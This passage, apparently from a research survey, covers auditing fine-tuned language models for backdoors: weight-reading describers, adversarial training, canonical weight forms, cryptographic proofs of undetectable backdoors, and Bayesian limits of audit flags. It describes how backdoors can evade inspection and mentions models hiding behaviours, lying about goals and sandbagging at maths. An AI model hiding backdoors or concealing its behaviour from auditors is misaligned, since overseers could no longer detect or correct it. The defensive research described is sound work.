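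Both signals also depend on the reference model, so the auditor has to know that it is genuine, for instance from a file that the original developer has signed, and can't take the uploader's word for which model it is. Choosing the wrong reference by honest mistake may not matter much. When Hurtado compared an abliterated chat model with the version from before chat training, the abliterated model's weight score fell from 1.0 to 0.77, and the audit still detected it.

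## Can describers be trained to resist deception?

A describer may misread a fine-tune because the publisher happened to train it with unusual settings, or because the publisher looked for something the describer would misread. Better training might help in both cases. For ordinary variation, the relevant measure is the describer's failure rate across the fine-tunes that people actually publish, but an attacker needs only one reliable way to make it fail and will use it every time. A describer that is right about 95 per cent of ordinary fine-tunes could therefore be wrong about every fine-tune from one attacker.

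Nearly all the published work is about ordinary variation.

### Blending fine-tunes

Introspection adapters learn from a few hundred fine-tunes and soon memorise them. Boëlle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one on 520 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B. After 300 steps, it had trained on each fine-tune about 18 times and its training loss was close to zero. Its verbalization rate on AuditBench, whose models are trained not to disclose their hidden behaviours, peaked at around 300 steps and then fell slightly.

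Their remedy, WaXup, makes new training examples by averaging old ones. It is based on mixup, a technique for image classifiers that blends two pictures pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. For two fine-tunes of base model M with weight differences Δ₁ and Δ₂, the blended model is

M + λΔ₁ + (1 − λ)Δ₂

where λ is between 0 and 1. Making a blend requires no further fine-tuning. It usually works because fine-tunes of the same base can be averaged without breaking, and the result tends to show something of both behaviours.

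Each blend also needs a correct description. When the answers are short, such as the name of a topic, WaXup keeps both answers and weights their losses by λ and 1 − λ. When the answers are whole sentences, it blends the two models equally and uses another language model to merge the descriptions. For example, one fine-tune describes everything as a frozen lake or a motionless statue, and another keeps mentioning people whose surnames begin with M. The description of their blend covers both habits. From the 520 fine-tunes, Boëlle and colleagues made 16,778 merged descriptions, which are much harder to memorise. The describer's prompt includes a hint when a model is a blend, but only during training.

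One test used Gemma 3 1B models fine-tuned for language tasks, such as translating Gujarati into Marathi. The describers trained on rank-16 adapters, and a language model scored their answers from 1 to 5. The table compares WaXup with two simpler ways of varying the training examples. One adds random noise to each number in the weight difference, typically about a tenth of that number's size. The other multiplies the whole difference by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3.

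| Training method | Score at rank 1 | Score at rank 16 | Score at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fine-tunes only | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.63 |
| Random noise | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.66 |
| Random rescaling | 4.68 | 4.80 | 4.79 |
| WaXup | 4.82 | 4.87 | 4.89 |

Noise made almost no difference. Rescaling gave about two-thirds of WaXup's improvement at ranks 16 and 64, so part of the benefit comes from more varied inputs. On AuditBench, however, rescaling only prevented the late decline, while WaXup kept improving well past the point where the ordinary describer peaked.

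The table gives little evidence about robustness to rank, because the ordinary describer did equally well at all three ranks. WaXup improved scores about as much at the rank used in training as at the others. In Goel and colleagues' hidden-topic test, where the describers trained on rank-1 adapters, WaXup gained 0.03 points at rank 1 and between 0.03 and 0.10 at higher ranks. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data was a more demanding test. On that test, WaXup improved faster than the ordinary method as the number of training fine-tunes grew, so it lost less from the change.

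The 90 language-task fine-tunes in the test were new, but the describers had trained on other fine-tunes for the same tasks, so they only had to recognise a familiar task in new weights. AuditBench is harder because its behaviours are also new and its adapters have rank 64 or 128 instead of 16. WaXup achieved its 4.7-point gain on AuditBench when three-quarters of the training examples were blends.

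| How the AuditBench model learned its behaviour | Training not to confess | Gain from WaXup (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Milder | 5.1 |
| Conversations | Stronger | 7.3 |
| Documents | Milder | 3.7 |
| Documents | Stronger | 0.36 |

The last group was already the hardest for the ordinary adapter, and blending hardly helped. Boëlle and colleagues acknowledge that blending recombines the fine-tunes it starts from and can't produce an unfamiliar behaviour. This seriously limits its use against an attacker, who can make a fine-tune unlike any the describer was trained on.

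### What goes into the training set

The alternative is to collect more varied fine-tunes, which Shenoy and colleagues found helps up to a point. On Qwen3-14B, the verbalization rate for AuditBench rose from 1.9 per cent with one family of behaviours to 10.0 per cent with five, then levelled off. With the larger Llama model, they saw no consistent improvement beyond six families. The number of fine-tunes in each family mattered much less, so they suggest using many more families with fewer fine-tunes in each.

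They also trained an adapter on every combination of seven of their eight families. Many of the differences were probably chance variation between runs, but correct reports of harm fell sharply after they added the harmless role-play family. Shenoy and colleagues propose fixing this by including both harmful and harmless behaviours in each family, so that the type of fine-tune no longer predicts the answer.

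The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the adapter got worse. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so an adapter that readily reports harm will sometimes name the right one by luck, and the benchmark has no clean models to test for false alarms. The adapter trained on harmless role-play may also have made fewer false reports of harm.

Activation oracles, which describe a model's internal activity instead of its weights, involve a similar trade-off. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), changing the mix of training data for one oracle raised its AUROC for detecting reward hacking, where a model games the way its work is scored, from 0.808 to 0.950. But the oracle did worse on the other four tests, and its average fell from 0.849 to 0.817.

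Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) built the most realistic training set so far in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They took 213 fine-tunes that other people had published on Hugging Face, rather than planting behaviours themselves, and measured the side effects. They gave each fine-tune and its base model 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks, and a language model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The describer then learned to report whether the fine-tune had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories, such as violence or cybercrime. It could do this to some extent for new fine-tunes and for categories left out of training.

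Yoshida and colleagues also redesigned the adapter. An ordinary introspection adapter takes each layer's input x, but theirs takes the base model's output, W₀x, and the fine-tune's contribution, BAx, as separate inputs, so it can distinguish what the fine-tuning changed from what was already there. On average, this gave better reports. The design works only when the fine-tune comes as a separate adapter, because otherwise the two contributions are already mixed.

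The correct answers used in training come from testing behaviour, which is a drawback for security. If one of the 213 fine-tunes had a backdoor with a secret trigger, it would answer the 1,523 prompts normally, and the describer would learn to call it unchanged. Training on public fine-tunes makes a describer better suited to accidental harm, but it can't teach the describer about harm that the tests don't find.

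### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training is the usual way to prepare a model for attacks. In ordinary training, a describer A learns to make its average loss L as small as possible over a fixed set of fine-tunes. In adversarial training, it learns to reduce the loss on the worst fine-tune an attacker could make:

min over A of [ max over Δ in S of L(A, Δ) ]

S is the set of weight differences that the attacker could produce and that still cause the harmful behaviour. For image classifiers, a program can find a nearly worst-case input by adjusting the pixels in a few steps, so it can generate a new attack on every training image. Adversarial training has worked reasonably well for these classifiers, and the two defences that used it in Athalye and colleagues' study did better than most.

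For a describer, each worst case is a whole fine-tune, which takes much more work to make, so the training would have to run in rounds. A red team (people who play the attacker) receives the current describer and makes fine-tunes with known harmful behaviours that the describer misreads. The team confirms that the behaviours still work. The fine-tunes then join the training set with true descriptions, the describer is retrained, and the red team attacks the new version. After several rounds, attackers who contributed nothing to the training set test the final describer.

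An example from another field shows why the fresh attackers are necessary. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses hardware measurements to judge whether a computer is training an AI model. It correctly classified 97.6 per cent of unfamiliar workloads when none were disguised. Its accuracy on a first round of disguised workloads ranged from 6 to 96 per cent, depending on the disguise. After training on those disguises, it was 100 per cent accurate on all of them, which on its own would have suggested that the problem was solved. But when the researchers left one disguise out of training, accuracy on that one ranged from 59 to 100 per cent.

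Nobody seems to have published such a loop for a describer. The preference stage in Shenoy and colleagues' method is a partial precedent because it trains the adapter to avoid its own wrong answers, but the fine-tunes that led to those answers weren't designed to cause them. Researchers have so far used the AuditBench models to test describers, not to train them. Merrill and Medley leave it to future work to train adapters that withstand their attack.

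Results with detectors are mixed and don't show whether the loop would work. New detectors caught a fixed attack in the Trojan Detection Challenge, but retrained ones failed against the adaptive attacker in Sahabandu and colleagues' study. Describing is also harder than detecting, because a describer must name the behaviour as well as detect it. A provider could keep its hardened describer private, but secrecy alone would not have protected PEFTGuard.

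### Equivalent forms of the same network

A program can generate one type of difficult example without a red team. Different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function, so the program can rewrite a fine-tune in many equivalent forms, all with the same correct description. Defenders could train a describer on these forms, or convert every fine-tune to one standard form before the describer reads it.

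Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, compared both approaches on tiny networks that each store one picture. Such a network takes a position and returns the brightness there, and a "reader" has to recognise the picture from the weights. Reordering the neurons leaves the picture unchanged, as does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight. These readers already ignored the order, so for the standard form Cha and colleagues only rescaled each neuron to give its incoming weights length 1.

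| Reader | Shapes, original weights | Shapes, equivalent weights | Digits, original weights | Digits, equivalent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.7% | 20.0% | 68.5% | 20.0% |
| Training on equivalent forms | 100% | 95.0% | 66.0% | 55.5% |
| Standard form | 95.0% | 95.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Uses the network's outputs | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 74.0% |

With ordinary training, the reader did little better than guessing among the six shapes once the weights were put in a different but equivalent form. Training on equivalent forms recovered most of the lost accuracy for shapes and much of it for digits. Converting the weights to a standard form recovered all of it, because every equivalent version becomes the same input. The reader in the last row runs the network at 81 positions and ignores the weights, so its answers can't depend on their form. It was at least as accurate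 as the others.

A reader may not be able to use all the information in a standard form. A simpler reader that took a complete standard form as one long list of numbers always gave the same answer for equivalent versions, but it recognised only 71.7 per cent of the shapes.

For language models, the right standard form depends on what the stranger publishes. Han and colleagues have one for adapters that gives the same result however the update BA is split into B and A. This form is enough if the auditor adds the adapter to a trusted copy of the base model, because the base model fixes the order and scale of everything else. It is not enough if the stranger publishes a complete model, because the stranger may have rewritten every part of it.

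In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) handle complete models with a different reader design. They convert the model to a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights on the connections, and read it with a network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the nodes. Extra nodes and connections mark which neurons belong together. The design accounts for reordered neurons, attention heads and vocabulary entries, as well as the infinitely many equivalent versions of the attention matrices. They prove that, under mild conditions, two models produce the same graph exactly when one can be rewritten as the other in these ways.

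On small language models, the reader halved the error of earlier graph-based readers in identifying which weights fine-tuning had modified. It doesn't cover equivalences from some kinds of rescaling, which the researchers suggest removing with a standard form. It returns labels and numbers, and nobody has yet connected a reader of this type to a language model that writes descriptions.

Introspection adapters can't simply adopt a standard form, because each one is a correction to the base model's weights in their original arrangement. Cha and colleagues warn that converting the weights only at test time gives a reader inputs unlike those it trained on. One solution is to train a new adapter on converted fine-tunes. Another is to treat the base model's arrangement as the standard and match the suspect model's neurons to it before the audit. This seems promising because an ordinary fine-tune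 stays close to its base, so the match should be easy to find. A model that is close to its base only after matching would also be suspicious, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons. However, no published work seems to have tested this approach with a describer.

Converting the weights to a standard form, even perfectly, would stop only attacks that leave the model's function unchanged. If an attacker trains the harmful behaviour in a way that causes the describer to give a wrong description, that changes the function, and the conversion can't undo it. Only training the describer on such examples might help.

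### How to test a hardened describer

A claim that a describer survived a red team means little unless readers know the attackers' access and budget. The test report should state whether the attackers had the describer's weights and training data, how many fine-tunes they made, how often they could query the describer and how much compute they used. It should also separate attackers who could only submit training data from those who could set the weights. Even if 50 attempts all fail, similar ones might still succeed almost 6 per cent of the time, and the result can't be extended to methods the team didn't try.

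Testers also have to prove that the harmful behaviour survives, and the Trojan Detection Challenge's rule of counting only working backdoors would work here too. If an attack is supposed to leave the model's function unchanged, they should run both versions and compare the outputs. Cha and colleagues did this for every network and found that, with low-precision arithmetic, rounding alone could substantially change the output of a mathematically equivalent network.

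The final test should use new attackers who use new training methods. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the way researchers train a test model strongly affects how well interpretability tools can read it, so ten attackers who all used the same method might provide little more evidence than one.

A correct report means little if the describer often says the same about models without the planted behaviour, so tests need clean controls. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used such a check on a tool that describes how fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity. The researchers made several fine-tunes, each associated with one word, and counted how often each word appeared in descriptions of the wrong fine-tunes. Most words rarely did, but "book" appeared in 40 per cent of descriptions of one base model's other fine-tunes, which explained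 why the tool had seemed so good at recognising the "book" model. A red-team test needs the same check for every behaviour the attackers plant. It also needs harmless fine-tunes, for which the describer should report that nothing is wrong.

Describers usually sample their answers, so testers need several answers to each question, both before and after an attack. Cha and colleagues had OpenAI's Astra recognise shapes from printed weights. Its answers to the same unchanged network differed 13.3 per cent of the time, so the 15.7 per cent rate of disagreement between original and rewritten networks is not clear evidence that the rewriting had an effect.

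Accuracy alone can also hide changes in a reader's answers. When the reader trained on equivalent forms was tested on rewritten digits, its accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points, but 38 per cent of its answers changed. Of 200 answers, 38 went from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right, and the other changes were from one wrong answer to another. An auditor who relied on a single answer would care about all these changes, not just the net loss.

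Finally, the main result reported should be the describer's performance against the most successful attacker. By that measure, the oracle Kabra and colleagues trained on harmless defects beats their hand-designed attention statistic, though the statistic did better on plain backdoors.

A describer can do much worse on some models than it does on average, and an attacker who knew which ones would build something similar. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an activation oracle on eight models that lied about their hidden goals. With the threshold set to allow 2 per cent false alarms on each model, the oracle flagged between 13 and 99 per cent of the lies from seven of them. It flagged only 18 of 282 lies, or 6 per cent, from the eighth, which deliberately did badly at maths.

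## Are there backdoors that no reading of the weights could find?

Better training can help a describer only if someone could find the backdoor in the weights with a realistic amount of computing time. Cryptographers have proved that for some networks, nobody could. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which tells it how to alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. For certain kinds of model, the bank can't distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even by examining every weight.

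### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training algorithm with one that produces a backdoored model and its key. A detector is any program that receives a model, runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n) and either flags the model or doesn't. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such detector, the difference

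|Pr(flags a backdoored model) − Pr(flags an honest model)|

is negligible, which means that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power as n grows. These two probabilities are the detector's true and false positive rates. If they are practically equal at every threshold, the AUROC is practically 0.5.

The definition has two main versions. With query access, the detector can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. With full access, it also receives the weights. Undetectability with full access is much stronger. It would also defeat describers, since anybody could turn a describer into a detector by flagging the models it describes as harmful.

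### The theorems of 2022

Each theorem depends on the assumption that some well-studied mathematical problem has no efficient solution.

| Kind of model | What the detector may use | Problem assumed to be infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Queries only | Inverting a one-way function |
| One hidden layer of random cosine units | Queries, weights and training data | Certain lattice problems, even on a quantum computer |
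| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Queries, weights and training data | Finding a planted clique |

The theorem about all classifiers uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Such signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester without the key can't forge one, so no test will reveal a difference. The weights don't help the tester find such an input, but reading them might show that the model contains a signature check. The theorem therefore rules out detection by testing but leaves open whether the backdoor can be detected from the weights.

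The other two theorems do cover inspection of the weights. They concern networks in which the hidden layer is made of fixed random numbers and training sets only the output weights. The dishonest company uses the same training algorithm and data as an honest one would, but replaces the random numbers with numbers that contain a secret pattern.

The proof works by contradiction. If an efficient detector could recognise the backdoored cosine networks, it could also be used to test whether a list of numbers was truly random or had the hidden regularity. Someone would use the list as a hidden layer, train the rest of the network as usual and run the detector on the result. But telling the two kinds of list apart is at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points). Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on that problem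 being infeasible. If it is, no efficient detector for these networks can exist.

The result for ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, has the same form, although Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch its proof. This result relies on the difficulty of finding a clique (a group of points all connected to each other) hidden in a random graph.

These theorems apply to a narrow class of networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they need a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, because the proof has to specify exactly what an honest network looks like. Ordinary training changes every layer, and no formula describes the resulting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. The backdoor may also be of little use to its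 owner. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find even better ways to fool the cosine networks.

### Deeper networks and language models

Later work extends the theory to larger networks, but each extension has a significant restriction. Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to show that a class of neural networks and language models can have backdoors that are undetectable even with full access to the model. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from, but it is still far too inefficient for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that, in that theorem, even the models without backdoors have to contain scrambled programs. Ordinary fine-tunes don't, so a model backdoored this way would presumably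 stand out in a public repository.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a limit on detecting backdoors in deep networks that holds however much computing time the detector has. The result requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, and the later layers to roughly preserve distances. Any detector's true and false positive rates then differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring some slowly growing factors. This bound is not zero, so the guarantee is only approximate. Compressing the input four times as strongly halves the bound.

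Unlimited computing time doesn't help a detector find this backdoor, even though the detector could then try every input. The backdoor is the trainer's knowledge of how to change an input a great deal while barely changing the output. Honestly trained networks also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, so finding one isn't evidence of a backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, only the dishonest trainer can find such pairs in a reasonable time. An attacker who wants a language model to insert malicious code on command would need a different kind of backdoor.

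Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), nobody with realistic computing power can set off these backdoors without the trigger, even with access to the weights, but they are not fully undetectable. An auditor might therefore notice that something is wrong with such a model without being able to make it misbehave. That would be enough for a firm deciding only whether to use the model, but a describer would have little chance of naming the trigger.

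### Backdoors installed through training data

All these constructions need an attacker who controls more than the labels in the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this requirement is unavoidable. The proof concerns the rule V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. In ordinary data poisoning, the model can learn V only from examples labelled according to it, so if training succeeds, the training procedure is an efficient method for learning V. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn V. If no efficient method can learn V, poisoning can't install it.

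Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. In two of the tests, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results, divide the sum by 1,024, and check whether the remainder was at least 512. The other rules came from published attacks on language models. The table shows how often the attacker's model and the defender's reconstruction were right on new inputs. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

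| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models classified at least 82 per cent of their training examples correctly but learned nothing that worked on new ones. The attacker never got a working backdoor that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

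This helps a provider that fine-tunes models on customers' data, because the customers control neither the random numbers nor the weights and so can't use the methods of the cryptographic constructions. But the proof assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. A customer could instead design the training inputs around a secret, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gains cryptographic protection this way. A stranger who publishes finished weights can use any of the cryptographic methods.

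The theorem also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor of a downloaded fine-tune usually lacks. It is therefore consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that their describers couldn't identify a single three-digit code. In one experiment, Kaneko started without examples and used an existing search method to find likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings, needed roughly three times as many examples for three to eight strings, and mostly failed for ten. However, Kaneko gave the search the backdoor's response, which an auditor wouldn't know either.

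### Spare capacity

A poisoned fine-tune with no cryptographic protection can still be hard to recognise. Reese and colleagues attributed poor detection in large models to spare capacity, and Huster and colleagues suggest that this capacity may make poisoning fundamentally hard to detect.

As a simplified example, suppose that a million weights vary independently among clean fine-tunes, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that a backdoor shifts every one of them by 0.004. A detector that used a single weight would have an AUROC of 0.501. But a detector given the direction of each shift could add up the weights, flipping the signs of those that shift downward. The total would shift by 4,000, with a standard deviation among clean models of 1,000, and the AUROC would be 0.998.

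Spreading a backdoor thinly leaves the evidence in the weights, but the detector then has to learn a million small directions, usually from a few hundred labelled models at most. More labelled models would help here, unlike with the cryptographic problem. But if the backdoor needs so small a change that even the total change is lost in ordinary variation, no detector can find it from those weights. Nobody has proved which case applies to large language models.

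### Judging one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender a different task, partly because of the 2022 theorems. Instead of judging a whole model, the defender judges a single input when the model receives it. They define success through a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
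2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description. A class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that nearly always wins for small enough ε, even against an attacker who knows the strategy.

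The random trigger is essential. Take the class of functions that answer 1 on one special input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, they could make x* the special input of f and give f* a different one. The defender would then nearly always see an answer of 0 on the input being checked, whether or not the function had a backdoor, and could only guess. If the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker chooses f, f almost certainly answers 0 on it, so f* must answer 1. The defender can then flag any input that gets a 1 and will almost never be wrong.

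With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − c·d·ε, where c is a constant and d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. To win, the defender collects the suspect function's answers on random inputs, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, the random sample will probably miss it, and the new function will answer as f would have. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

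The general version of this strategy takes exponential time, but it becomes efficient if the class has an efficient learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all reasonably small logic circuits has no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can compute anything such circuits can, so the same is true of neural networks in general.

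Sometimes examining how a function works is much faster than relearning it. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and a random input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching an answer 30 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve such a deep answer, so the defender only needs to count the questions the tree asks about each input. This is encouraging for auditing models from the inside, but the method doesn't transfer easily. For logic formulas, Christiano and colleagues give a backdoored example in which every component regularly receives every combination of inputs, so nothing looks unusual when the trigger arrives.

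Real attackers choose their own triggers, so the positive results don't directly protect an auditor. The negative result still applies, because an attacker can pick a trigger at random.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a defence that removes backdoors whether or not anyone could detect them. They compare it to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

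The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. To find 12 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and has the program compute 12 + 7 = 19, then 30 − 7 = 23, and then 19 + 23 = 42. Each of the three steps fails about 15 per cent of the time, so the result is right at least 55 per cent of the time. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. A wrong answer planted for 12 + 30 has almost no effect, because the user hardly ever asks the program that question.

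The 2024 paper proves that similar methods work when the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial, or a function made up of a few strong Fourier components, such as a shallow decision tree. In the linear case, the defender draws a line through the original input and queries the model at two other points on it. The points are chosen so that each one, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, so the attacker can't have prepared for it. The defender extrapolates linearly from the two answers to estimate the correct answer at the original input, then repeats this with many lines and takes the median estimate.

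This method needs no clean training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n. However, extending the line magnifies errors. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the basic version needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 1,000 input variables, the model's error on those inputs must be at most δ/20,000.

These methods don't use the weights, so it doesn't matter how well the backdoor is hidden there. They also make no security assumption about the model. They rely on the structure of the correct answers, and they don't yet help with language models because nobody knows a rule for deriving the right reply to one prompt from the replies to other, randomly chosen prompts.

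The 2022 paper also proposes a simpler method, averaging the model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input. This requires less structure, but it works only if the alterations are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design the backdoor to use a larger change.

### What this would mean for low-rank adapters

None of the theorems above is specifically about low-rank adapters. Proving that some adapter backdoor is undetectable with full access would first require describing the distribution of honest adapters. Training changes their A matrices from random starting values, and the product BA depends on the data, the settings and the base model. The proof would also have to link detection to a problem believed to be infeasible. Even a small adapter has room for a cryptographic key of a few thousand bits,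 so size is not an obstacle. It is less clear whether a low-rank correction could make an existing language model do the necessary calculations reliably.

By Christiano and colleagues' bound, a defender with unlimited computing time could recognise a random trigger for an adapter if the backdoor changed the answer on far fewer than one in d inputs, where d is the VC dimension of the class of possible adapters. A class of N functions has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, because it can't produce more than N combinations of answers. On any yes-or-no question, such as whether the model complies with a request, d is therefore at most the number of bits in the adapter. The 13-number adapters of Morris and colleagues take up 208 bits. A rank-16 adapter for the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B has 8.4 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at 16 bits each. The defender could therefore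 recognise a trigger for the larger adapter if the backdoor changed the answer on far fewer than one in 134 million inputs, and a particular four-word phrase could easily be that rare.

To make this practical, the defender would need an efficient way to relearn an adapter's behaviour from its answers. Ordinary LoRA training is an obvious candidate, but it would have to work for every adapter an attacker might publish, including those that ordinary training would never produce.

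## How much should an auditor believe a report read from weights?

No tool finds every backdoor, and most tools sometimes flag harmless models, so a report can only raise or lower an auditor's confidence that a fine-tune is bad. The size of the change depends on how often the tool gives that report for bad fine-tunes compared with clean ones. The auditor's final confidence also depends on how common bad fine-tunes are.

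Bayes' rule combines these. It is simplest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If 1 per cent of fine-tunes are bad, the odds that a randomly chosen one is bad are 1 to 99. These are the prior odds, and a report turns them into posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | bad) / P(report | clean)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the fine-tune is bad than if it is clean. When the report is just a detector's flag, this ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If the ratio is 1, the report gives the auditor no evidence about whether the fine-tune is bad.

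### What a flag is worth

Kabra and colleagues' oracle detected 94 per cent of plain backdoors in toy networks at a threshold where it also flagged 20 per cent of clean networks, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.7. If those rates held for real adapters and 1 per cent of adapters were backdoored, a flagged adapter would have a 4.5 per cent chance of being backdoored. Among 10,000 adapters, the oracle would flag 94 of the 100 backdoored ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones.

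Most people expect a higher figure because they think about the tool's accuracy and forget how rare bad fine-tunes are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how it applies to software that detects computer intruders. In his example, a small office produces a million log records a day, and intruders affect about 20 of them. Even software that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also expected that staff who mostly see false alarms would soon ignore every alarm. The same problem affects human auditors. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, calculated that if 1 per cent of research projects contained sabotage,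 only about 1.6 per cent of their auditors' flags would be right.

A lower false positive rate helps much more than a higher detection rate. A tool that caught only 56.2 per cent of bad fine-tunes but flagged just 1 per cent of clean ones would have a likelihood ratio of 56. Its flag would raise the probability that an adapter is bad from 1 to 36 per cent. Among the same 10,000 adapters, it would flag 56 bad ones and 99 clean ones.

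### An auditing agent with few false alarms

Those last two rates come from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), which introduces an AI agent that helps a provider check a customer's fine-tune before releasing it. The agent doesn't read weights, but the same arithmetic applies to any tool that flags fine-tunes.

The agent is Claude Sonnet 4. It can read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, ask the model the same question before and after fine-tuning, and run code. It can also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and adapt them to what it found in the data, for example by adding a suspected trigger to each one. At the end, it gives the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10.

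Egler and colleagues tested it on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, all made from OpenAI's GPT models. Some of the attacks taught the model a cipher for harmful requests, one hid a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones, and another trained the model on number sequences that a misaligned model had written. The harmless fine-tunes included one for the Kashmiri language, one about proteins and disease, and one that wrote insecure code for teaching purposes. The agent audited each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 260 audits per set. The table shows how many audits of the attacks the agent flagged when the threshold allowed a given rate of false alarms.

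| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

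The likelihood ratio of 56 is uncertain because only 100 of the 260 audits were of harmless fine-tunes, so the false positive rate of 1 per cent represents a single audit. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, the agent with all its tools would have caught 6.2 per cent of the attacks instead of 56.2. One false alarm in 100 is also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of nearly 5 per cent. The likelihood ratio would then be 12, and a flag would raise the probability to 11 per cent instead of 36. Even this is optimistic, because the 100 audits cover only five fine-tunes.

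Egler and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same audits they then scored. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious instructions in the text that AI agents read, chooses its threshold the same way. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since a real user has to set the threshold in advance.

A score just below the threshold provides very little evidence either way. Raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 per cent flags another 4 percentage points of harmless audits and another 3.9 points of attacks. Scores in that range are about equally common in both groups, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

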